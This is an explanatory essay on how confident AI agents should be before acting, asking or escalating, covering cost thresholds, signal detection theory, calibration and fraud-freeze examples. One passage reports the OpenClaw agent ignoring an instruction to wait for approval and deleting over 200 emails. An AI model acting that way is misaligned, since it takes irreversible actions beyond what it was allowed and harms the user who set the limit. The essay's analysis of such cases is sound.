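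*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) may be the first paper to work out how sure a software agent on a personal computer should be before it acts. Its agent, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in. Horvitz plotted the expected value of each choice as a straight line against the probability. The lines cross at two points, which are the thresholds for asking and for acting. These thresholds can change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting rises. A larger screen lowers it, because an unwanted window covers less of the user's work.

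DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, apply the rule to agents built on language models. They prove that an agent with a perfectly calibrated estimate of its chance of being right minimizes expected loss by escalating to a reviewer whenever that estimate is below 1 − (loss from asking / loss from an error). They also prove that systematic bias in the estimate increases expected loss, and that a larger bias increases it more. Bias can lead an overconfident agent to act when it should ask, or an underconfident one to take up the reviewer's time unnecessarily.

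Calculating a threshold from how bad each kind of mistake would be can make an agent's decisions worse if its probabilities are poor. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that decide when to offer a computer user unrequested help. When the probabilities were uncalibrated, agents using a threshold calculated this way offered help on 39% of the occasions when it was welcome, compared with 92% for a plain 50% threshold. The calculated threshold also led to a larger share of unwelcome offers. The calculation assumes that events given a 17% probability happen 17% of the time. Whether current models' stated probabilities are that reliable is a separate empirical question.

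### Irreversible and very large losses

Suppose an email agent tidies an inbox. Leaving an unwanted message there costs the user 1 cent's worth of attention. Archiving a wanted message costs 5 cents, because the user has to search for it. Permanently deleting a wanted message costs $20 on average, since most are trivial but a few are important. The agent should therefore be at least 83% sure that a message is unwanted before archiving it, and at least 99.95% sure before deleting it. If it is 99% sure, it should archive the message but not delete it.

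In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an agent called OpenClaw had cleared out Yue's email. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for approval. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent deleted more than 200 messages, and Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the workflow had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. That record was evidence of how often the agent made mistakes when they did little harm. In the real inbox U was much higher, so the same record justified less autonomy.

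The agent also acted on many messages at once. The messages that Willison (2026) reproduced include a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. For a command like this, U is the harm of losing every wanted message it covers, so a threshold calculated for a single message would be far too low. If the command only moved messages to a trash folder, as its wording suggests, Yue may have had time to restore them, which would make the mistake much less harmful.

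As U grows, the threshold approaches 100%. In the next table, M stays at $1,000 and the fraud rate stays at 1 account in 1,000. The last column gives the false positive rate at which the PPV of an agent with 99% sensitivity would equal the threshold.

| Cost of an unwarranted action | Action threshold | False positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 16.7% | 1 in 200 |
| $1,000 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
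| $10,000 | 90.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Dollar amounts can understate the largest losses. In dollars, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million counts the same in the formula as a certain loss of $1,000. A large bank might reasonably see no difference between the two, but a customer who would lose a house would. The formula still works if U and M measure how bad each outcome is for the people affected. Elkan notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and Horvitz scores outcomes on a scale of usefulness from zero to one.

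As long as U is finite and a missed action has some downside, the formula puts the threshold below 100%, so a sufficiently reliable agent could meet it. The formula alone therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes made, that no attainable accuracy is enough for certain actions. Treating the loss as infinitely bad would rule the action out for agents, but also for people, since they make mistakes too. It would also give no guidance when holding back carries some risk of the same loss.

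The claim is more convincing with the stress on "attainable". Some errors would remain even with a better model, because the agent's information doesn't distinguish the cases. If one in fifty accounts with a certain pattern of transfers belongs to an honest customer, and nothing else in the records tells that customer from the fraudsters, no agent using those records can be more than 98% sure that such an account is fraudulent, so it cannot meet a 99.9% threshold. Even where the evidence is good enough in principle, the deployer has to show that the agent makes fewer than one false positive in a million, which would take an enormous test.

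An agent needs to be even surer before acting alone if someone can review its decision. For a mistake that costs $1 million, an agent with no one to ask may act if its chance of error is below about 1 in 1,000. If a reliable person can check the case for $10, the agent should act alone only if its chance of error is below 1 in 100,000. So there are probably some actions that no current agent is accurate enough to take without approval, but this depends on the evidence the agent has and on how cheaply someone can check its work.

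### Making mistakes cheaper

A deployer who looks only at unwarranted actions will set the threshold too high, because failing to act also does harm. In the account-freezing example, banning automatic freezes without replacing them with review costs $1 million. The harm can also be irreversible, since money that a fraudster sends abroad may never come back.

Fraudsters can also withdraw money while an account waits for review. Suppose they take an average of $500 in that time. Asking then costs $10 plus $500 times the probability of fraud, and the probability at which the agent should freeze without asking falls from 95% to 27%. Accounts with a 9% chance of fraud should still go to the reviewer, at an expected cost of $55, compared with $90 for leaving them alone and $182 for freezing them. But when fraud is fairly likely and money is leaving quickly, insisting on approval could do more harm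 than an occasional wrongful freeze.

Deployers can also lower the threshold by reducing U, without making the agent more accurate. Suppose the email agent moves messages to a trash folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, and users notice and restore 95% of the wanted ones in that time, at a cost of 5 cents each. The average cost of a mistake falls from $20 to about $1.05, and the agent may now be wrong about once in 100 deletions instead of once in 2,000. Spending limits similarly reduce U for an agent that makes purchases, but a limit on each purchase does not cap the total, so an agent with a $50 limit can still waste $5,000 on a hundred orders.

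Horvitz advised designers to limit the harm from wrong guesses and to prefer "doing less" correctly when the agent is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user choose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives similar advice. It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and to ask where appropriate. It also recommends controlling side effects to reduce the impact of mistakes.

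Wells Fargo's account freezes show how much the choice of action can matter. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) found that the bank relied largely on an automated system to identify suspicious deposits between 2011 and 2016. It typically responded by freezing all of the customer's accounts, and customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average. Without admitting or denying the findings, the bank agreed to pay over $160 million to more than a million customers, or very roughly $160 each. The order requires the bank to use a lesser restraint, such as a hold on the suspicious deposit alone, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

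Suppose a hold on one deposit costs an honest customer $50 instead of $200 and stops fraud just as well. The action threshold falls from 16.7% to 4.8%, which is below the agent's 9% PPV. Acting on every flag would then cost about $510,000, half as much as doing nothing, even though the agent makes the same errors as before. If the hold prevented only 80% of the loss from each fraud, the total would be about $708,000, still less than doing nothing. Human review at $10 a case would remain cheaper than either. Acting on these flags without review would be cheaper only if a wrongful hold cost less than about $11.

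Reversibility lowers U only as far as people notice mistakes and can correct them quickly. Wells Fargo's freezes were reversible in that customers eventually got their money back, but anyone who missed a rent payment in the meantime was still harmed.

### Who sets the costs

Horvitz let LookOut's users set the costs or the thresholds themselves, which made sense because the same person benefited from the agent's help and put up with its mistakes. In medicine, too, the patient usually bears both the disease and the side effects, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the threshold for how heavily the patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of disease. But when a bank freezes accounts, it avoids fraud losses while honest customers bear most of the harm from its errors.

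Suppose the bank pays $10 of the $200 cost of a wrongful freeze and the customer bears the other $190. If the bank counts only its own costs, its threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%, and freezing every flagged account looks like a good policy.

| Policy | Cost to the bank | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze every flagged account | $109,900 | $1,898,100 |
| Review every flagged account | $119,800 | $0 |

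The bank saves $9,900 by removing the reviewer, and its customers lose $1.9 million. The bank's arithmetic is correct, and its estimate of the agent's PPV may be excellent. Elkan's card example has the same limitation, because the $20 it assigns to refusing a legitimate transaction covers only what the bank loses by annoying the customer, and the customer may lose more.

Regulators can make a deployer pay for some of the harm its system causes. During the pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards and used a simple fraud filter that automatically froze accounts. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* states that the filter set "a low bar" for a freeze and harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders, some of whom spent hours a day on hold trying to reach the bank. The bank had little reason to fear losing these customers because it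 was the exclusive provider in California. Besides the fines, the regulator ordered it to return wrongly denied money and compensate people for the time their accounts were frozen, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A bank that expects to pay such compensation has to include its customers' losses in its own U. It has less incentive to do so if it expects the penalty to come years later, or not at all.

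Klaros, a consultancy, observed that every fraud rule produces some false positives and that the CFPB had not said when a bank's rules become "faulty". One possible standard, based on the action threshold, is that a filter that freezes accounts automatically is too loose if its PPV is below U ÷ (U + M), with the customer's losses included in U. To apply it, a regulator would need the bank's PPV and an estimate of customer harm that does not rely on the bank alone.

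## Does a more accurate agent make fewer costly mistakes?

A new version of the bank's agent could have a higher accuracy than the old one and still do more damage. An agent's errors depend on how well it can tell fraudulent accounts from honest ones, and on how much evidence it requires before it freezes an account. An accuracy figure combines these two factors. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later applied to perception, measures them separately.

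### Two overlapping distributions

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, illustrate the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, a pressure below 10 always means a healthy eye and a pressure above 40 always means glaucoma. Readings in between occur in both groups, so no threshold catches every case without misdiagnosing some healthy patients. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 20 or above finds 90% of the cases but misdiagnoses half of the healthy patients. A threshold of 35 would spare nearly all the healthy patients but miss more than half of the sick ones.

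The bank's agent can be described in the same way. Suppose it gives each account a score, and the honest accounts' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fraudulent accounts' scores follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). An evaluator can calculate it from the agent's error rates:

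d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(99%) is 2.326, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. For the account-freezing agent, d′ is 2.326 − (−2.326), or about 4.65. A system that could not tell the two kinds of account apart would have a d′ of zero.

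Psychologists call the position of the threshold the *criterion* and measure it from the midpoint between the two means. The agent's threshold is at the midpoint, so its criterion is zero and its two error rates are equal. Raising the threshold makes the agent act less often but doesn't change d′.

Moving the threshold from one end of the scale to the other traces out the agent's ROC curve, the graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate. For a system that guesses, the curve is a straight diagonal line. As d′ increases, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the system catches every fraud and freezes no honest account. Changing the threshold only moves the agent to another point on the same curve, so the curve improves only if the agent gets better at telling fraudulent accounts from honest ones.

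### Where to put the threshold

The *likelihood ratio* of a score is how many times more probable that score is for a fraudulent account than for an honest one. It equals the height of the fraud curve at that score divided by the height of the honest curve. At the midpoint the two curves are equally high, so the ratio is 1. The original agent therefore freezes any account whose score is even slightly more typical of fraudulent accounts than of honest ones, although honest accounts are 999 times as common.

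The best ratio follows from the action threshold, U ÷ (U + M). Expressed as odds, that threshold is U ÷ M, so freezing is worthwhile when the odds of fraud are above U ÷ M. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the agent saw the account multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The agent should therefore freeze an account when

likelihood ratio ≥ [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × (U ÷ M)

The right-hand side, the odds against fraud times the ratio of the error costs, is the optimal criterion in Green and Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan credit the derivation to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Their version lists the benefits of correct decisions separately, whereas U and M already include them.

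For the bank, the required ratio is 999 × (200 / 1,000), or about 200. With two normal curves of equal width, the score with this ratio is d′/2 + ln(200)/d′, which is 2.33 + 1.14, or about 3.46.

| | Original threshold | Lowest-cost threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio required | 1 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.027% |
| Fraudulent accounts frozen | 990 | 883 |
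| Honest accounts frozen | 9,990 | 265 |
| PPV | 9% | 77% |
| Total cost | $2,008,000 | $170,000 |

The cost falls by more than 90%, although the agent is no better at recognizing fraud than before. It now misses 117 frauds instead of 10, which costs an extra $107,000, but it freezes the accounts of 9,725 fewer honest customers. Sending every account flagged at the original threshold to a reliable reviewer would cost even less, about $120,000.

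An account exactly at the new threshold has a 16.7% chance of being fraudulent. The PPV is much higher because most of the frozen accounts score well above the threshold. A PPV above 16.7% therefore doesn't show that a bank's threshold is right.

These figures depend on the shape of the curves, and real scores may not have equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions and treated the probability a model assigned to its answer as evidence that the answer was right. In all 42 conditions, this evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. If the fraudulent accounts' scores were 25% more spread out than the honest accounts' scores, and the agent still had 99% sensitivity and specificity at its original threshold, the lowest possible cost would be about $127,000. If they were 20% less spread out, it would be about $228,000.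 In both cases, the bank should raise the threshold a long way.

A more serious problem would be a small group of honest customers whose scores resemble those of fraudsters. If 1 honest account in 1,000 were like this, the agent would freeze about 880 of them even at the new threshold, adding $176,000 to the cost. A test on a few thousand accounts could easily miss such a group, so the bank shouldn't rely on the normal curve to predict a false positive rate as low as 0.027%.

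### HIV tests and cracked wings

Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. HIV blood tests, for example, measured a continuous quantity, and each manufacturer chose the level that counted as positive. Swets and colleagues compared three widely used tests from the 1980s. Two were equally good at telling infected from uninfected blood, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, but one caught 95% of infections with a false positive rate of 17%, and the other caught 92% with a rate of 5%. Swets and colleagues could think of no good reason to approve both for the same use.

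Manufacturers had set these HIV test thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Nobody changed them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. The same thresholds were also used for groups with very different infection rates, from about 30 in 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 in 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If false positives and false negatives were equally harmful, the optimal threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would be about 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors. A developer who sells one fraud agent with one fixed threshold to many banks makes the same mistake if the banks' fraud rates differ widely. Swets and colleagues report in *Better Decisions through Science* that by 2000, better confirmatory tests had made false HIV diagnoses rare.

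The right threshold for flagging cracks in aircraft wings is harder to judge by intuition. Cracks are so rare that a low threshold would ground an unworkable number of sound planes, even though a missed crack can kill everyone on board and a false alarm only takes a plane out of service. Choosing a threshold therefore requires knowing the base rate as well as how bad each kind of error is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point about how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a hypothesis.

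In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians look for cracks with ultrasound or electrical currents. The technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. They evidently had no common threshold for reporting a crack, and Swets and colleagues found no published sign that anyone had responded to the problem. The bases also differed greatly in how well their technicians could tell cracked metal from sound metal. The Air Force needed both better training at the weaker bases and an agreed threshold, but a single accuracy score for each technician would not have distinguished between these two problems.

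### Collision warnings

Even an excellent sensor with a sensible threshold can produce mostly false alarms. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) analysed devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers already had cheap, reliable radars, low-noise sensors and accurate detection algorithms for particular kinds of crash. The paper showed that the probability of a collision after a warning could still be quite low, because collisions are rare.

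Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the situations a device assesses would end in a collision, and that the device has 99.9% sensitivity and specificity. Its d′ is about 6.2, so it discriminates much better than the bank's agent. But only about 1 in 11 of its warnings is genuine, the same 9% PPV as the agent's, because collisions in this example are a tenth as common as fraud.

The designer could require more evidence before the device warns the driver, but that means waiting. As Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary. Some warnings turn out to be unnecessary only because the situation changed afterwards, for instance when the car in front sped up again, and no sensor could have prevented them. Since a needless warning does the driver very little harm compared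 with a crash, a PPV of 9% may be acceptable for a device that beeps, but it would be much less acceptable for one that brakes hard on a motorway. Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who ignored the base rate when balancing false alarms against misses.

### Thresholds in language models

The models inside today's agents can have similar accuracy but make opposite mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it was needed, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. These scores don't show that the first model should act more often and the second less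 often.

The researchers then lowered four models' thresholds for acting by training each to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had altered. The models' ability to tell when action was warranted did not change significantly. On other benchmarks, the same change could raise or lower balanced accuracy. Accuracy rose by up to six percentage points where a model had started out too reluctant to act. Where a model had started out too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell or stayed about the same, and in one case it dropped by about ten points.

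A deployer is more likely to adjust an agent by changing its instructions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer writes for a model. Every model was more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. At a d′ of 2.4, the average shift from answering prompts to refusing prompts would raise refusals from about 74% to 82% of unsafe requests, and from about 4% to 7% of safe ones. The study covered only refusals, and it tested the three most advanced models on only about 30 requests each. Still, the results suggest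 that telling an agent to "be careful" will mostly make it act less often, but not make it much better at recognizing when to act.

Updates can also change a model's threshold. Dong and colleagues asked 44 models whether to use a tool in simple physical situations, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Of two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B, one was reluctant to approve the tool and the other was too willing. A model's threshold on these questions didn't reliably predict its threshold on other benchmarks, so a bank would have to measure the threshold on its own accounts, and again after each update.

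### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy does track what matters in some cases. The expected cost per account is

base rate × miss rate × M + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × U

If a new agent has both a lower miss rate and a lower false positive rate, both terms fall, so the agent is more accurate and better for every bank, whatever its fraud rate and error costs. Progress in AI often makes this possible. A larger d′ lets a developer reduce both error rates at once, and Dong and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally discriminated better. A rise in accuracy therefore often indicates a better system, but a buyer needs the two error rates to be sure that neither has got worse.

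Very high accuracy also limits the total damage. If an agent is 99.99% accurate on the bank's real accounts, it makes 100 errors in a million. Even if all 100 were missed frauds, they would cost only $100,000, less than any option considered so far. This argument holds only if the error rate is far below the base rate of fraud, since doing nothing is already 99.9% accurate. It also fails if a single error can be ruinous.

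Accuracy ranks agents correctly when both kinds of error cost the same and the test has the same mix of cases as the deployment, because total cost is then the number of errors multiplied by the cost of one error. If the costs differ, an evaluator can correct for this by changing the test's mix. A missed fraud costs the bank five times as much as a wrongful freeze, so the test set should contain five times as many frauds per honest account as the bank really has, or 5 for every 999. On that test, the original agent would be 99% accurate and doing nothing would be 99.5% accurate, so the agent would have twice the error rate, as it has twice the cost. But the ranking would hold only for banks where the ratio of frauds to honest accounts, multiplied by the cost ratio, is also 5 to 999.

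### A more accurate agent that costs more

Developers usually don't know a bank's costs, and many tune their systems for accuracy. This treats the two errors as equally serious, which raises the required likelihood ratio from 200 to 999. Suppose a developer raises the agent's d′ from 4.65 to 4.8 and tunes the new version for accuracy.

| | Frauds missed | Honest accounts frozen | Accuracy | Total cost |
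|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, lowest-cost threshold | 117 | 265 | 99.962% | $170,000 |
| Old agent, most accurate threshold | 200 | 69 | 99.973% | $213,800 |
| New agent, most accurate threshold | 168 | 62 | 99.977% | $180,400 |

The new agent is better at telling fraudulent accounts from legitimate ones, and it makes 40% fewer errors than the old agent does when the old agent is set to its lowest-cost threshold. The new agent still costs about $10,000 more because it misses more fraud, which is the more expensive error. If each missed fraud cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the old agent, with its threshold adjusted for the new costs, would cost about $760,000, and the new one, still tuned for accuracy, would cost about $1.7 million.

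The bank shouldn't reject the new agent for this reason, because with its threshold set for the original costs, the agent would cost about $143,000, the least of all. But the bank can only set the threshold this way if the developer provides the scores, or at least a way to adjust the threshold. If the agent only returns a decision to freeze or not, the bank has to accept the developer's view of how serious each error is.

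### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent account scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for a system that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. For the original agent it is about 0.9995.

The area under the curve is useful for comparing how well systems discriminate, but, as Cacioli points out, it does not show where on the curve a system operates. The agent's area is the same at its original threshold, which costs $2 million, as at the lowest-cost threshold, which costs $170,000.

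The area under the curve can also rise while a system gets worse at its task. Cacioli varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. As the temperature rose, the area increased in every condition, meaning that the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. But the models also gave fewer right answers, and one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%.

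When the condition is rare, most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds nobody should use. A bank with fraud in 1 account in 1,000 needs a false positive rate well below 1%, so only the far left edge of the graph matters. Suppose one agent recognizes 80% of frauds by a trace that no honest account shows, but cannot distinguish the other 20% from honest accounts. Its area is 0.90, and it can freeze 800 fraudulent accounts and no honest ones, at a total cost of $200,000. A second agent, whose scores for fraudulent and honest accounts follow normal curves of equal width, has an area of 0.95. Even at its best threshold, it misses 867 frauds and freezes 290 honest accounts. That costs about $925,000, only slightly less than doing nothing.

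## Do AI agents know when to act and when to ask?

A bank can choose the right threshold and still get bad decisions from its agent, because a threshold helps only if the agent's confidence tracks its chance of being right and its actions follow that confidence.

### Calibration and picking out errors

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the accounts it rates 80% likely to be fraudulent should be fraudulent.

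An agent needs more than calibration to decide when to ask. Suppose two agents each propose 1,000 freezes, of which 900 are correct. Agent A reports 90% confidence every time. Agent B reports 99.8% confidence in 500 freezes, of which 1 is wrong; 97.7% in 300, of which 7 are wrong; and 54% in 200, of which 92 are wrong. Both agents are calibrated and 90% accurate, but only Agent B's confidence shows which freezes are more likely to be wrong.

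In *selective prediction*, a system uses the reject option whenever its confidence is below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system acts on, and *risk* is its error rate among those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls.

| Coverage | Risk, Agent A | Risk, Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

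At the earlier costs of $200 for a wrongful freeze and $10 for a review, the threshold for freezing without asking is 95%. Agent A never reaches it, so the bank reviews all 1,000 cases for $10,000. Agent B freezes 800 accounts without asking, 8 of them wrongly, and sends 200 to the reviewer. The wrongful freezes cost $1,600 and the reviews cost $2,000, for a total of $3,600.

Suppose Agent B reported 80%, 70% and 60% for the same three groups. It would be badly calibrated, and at a 95% threshold it would ask about every case. But its risk-coverage curve would stay the same, because the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases. The bank could investigate a sample, find that Agent B is correct about 98% of the time when it reports 70%, and lower the threshold to match. The same correction would not help with Agent A.

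The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It rewards both calibration and the ability to separate errors from correct answers. Lower is better, and here Agent A scores 0.09 and Agent B 0.058. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to compare 15 language models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

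### Confidence thresholds in robots

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, studied classifiers that recognize what a person is doing, so that a robot can act on the result or fall back on a safe default. On a data set of seven activities filmed from the person's point of view, the classifier was wrong 36.5% of the time overall and 19.9% of the time among the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence.

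Whether that is good enough depends on how bad an error is compared with deferring. If an error is 20 times as bad, acting is better only when the chance of error is below 5%, so even this most confident tenth is too unreliable to act on as a group. When the researchers raised the penalty for an error from half the penalty for deferring to 20 times that penalty, the best cutoff on their uncertainty scale fell from 1.0, which accepts every prediction, to 0.236, which defers many of them.

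The threshold for acting mattered much more than the method of measuring uncertainty. Seven methods, some of which needed several models or 30 runs of a single model, led to nearly identical decisions about when to act. In a simplified simulation of a robot steering through a narrow passage, letting the robot act more often raised the collision rate from 7% to 35%.

Telling a very inaccurate agent to act only when it is sure still does not make it safe. Gaus and colleagues trained the classifiers on different amounts of data and found that confidence ranked errors reliably only once accuracy passed a certain level, about 33% on one data set, 58% on another and 70% on a third.

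Confidence was also a poor guide on unfamiliar activities. The classifier averaged 74% confidence on activities left out of its training data, compared with 66% on those it had learned. It probably matched each new activity to a familiar one that looked similar. A bank's agent could make the same mistake with a new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary spending, and a strict confidence threshold would not catch it.

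### The thresholds language models already have

Language models have a threshold for asking even when nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint and the hint's accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate the case to a person.

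By comparing cases with more and less accurate hints, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if the hint were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't say how bad a wrong decision would be compared with an escalation. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its agent's threshold by 38 percentage points, even if it kept the same instructions.

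The researchers then withheld the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This method is rough because a model may not use its own estimate the way it uses a stated figure. The inferred estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments, errors that a check of the average alone would miss.

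Next, the researchers told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should act only when their chance of being right was above 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often the models made the correct decision about whether to escalate.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal reasoning | 62% | 65% |
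| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost of acting. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in the training. The model had learned the calculation, but it still needed to be given the probability. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right at the four-to-one cost ratio.

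### Acting against a stated belief

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's choices follow from its own probability estimates. They used six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out. They first gave the model the evidence and asked only for the probability of the event. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence, said how bad each kind of error would be, and asked for both a probability and a choice. The probability at which the correct choice changed ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on how bad each error was. The researchers described these stakes in eight ways, including as insurance, bets and trades.

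When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer, compared with half if they had chosen by coin flip. Mentioning how bad a mistake would be also changed the probabilities themselves, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. They should not have changed, because the harm of failing to help a student does not affect whether the student will drop out.

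Reasoning step by step reduced contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the models, though the others still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases. Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning brought those three below 2% on the kinds of description they had trained on. What the models learned carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases when their training had left out a whole type of description. A bank would have to test an agent on the exact wording it planned to use.

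The training could make a model consistent but not better informed, because it always trained the model towards its own original probability. It did teach the models to notice when a cost was missing. Models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases before training and in 85% to more than 99% afterwards. Five of the six models did best when one model checked that both costs were present and another made the decision.

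Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found frontier models, the most capable available, to be fairly coherent. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that several frontier models almost never declined to answer, even when extreme penalties for errors made declining the best choice most of the time.

Models do take some account of their confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model declined questions far more often when its confidence was low. Raising its confidence by 10 percentage points cut the odds of declining by about 36%. It declined 44% of the questions and got 71% of the rest right, compared with 66% when it had to answer everything. But a model that declines the questions it is less sure of can still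 fail to decline more often when errors become more serious.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether abstaining more often means following a confidence threshold, using 12 versions of small open models. Each prompt told the model to answer only if its probability of being right was above a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Likewise, if an agent asks more often after being told to "be careful", that doesn't show that it is asking about the right cases.

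Moon also tried having ordinary software, rather than the model, compare the probability with the threshold. The software first corrects the model's probability using examples with known answers, then applies the threshold, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. At a threshold of 50%, this beat the models' own decisions. But at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than the models' own decisions when the correction came from one set of trivia questions and the test used another. A bank can fix the comparison by moving it into its own software, but it still needs investigated accounts of its own to correct the probabilities.

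### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Part of the problem may come from how developers test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks therefore push them towards guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

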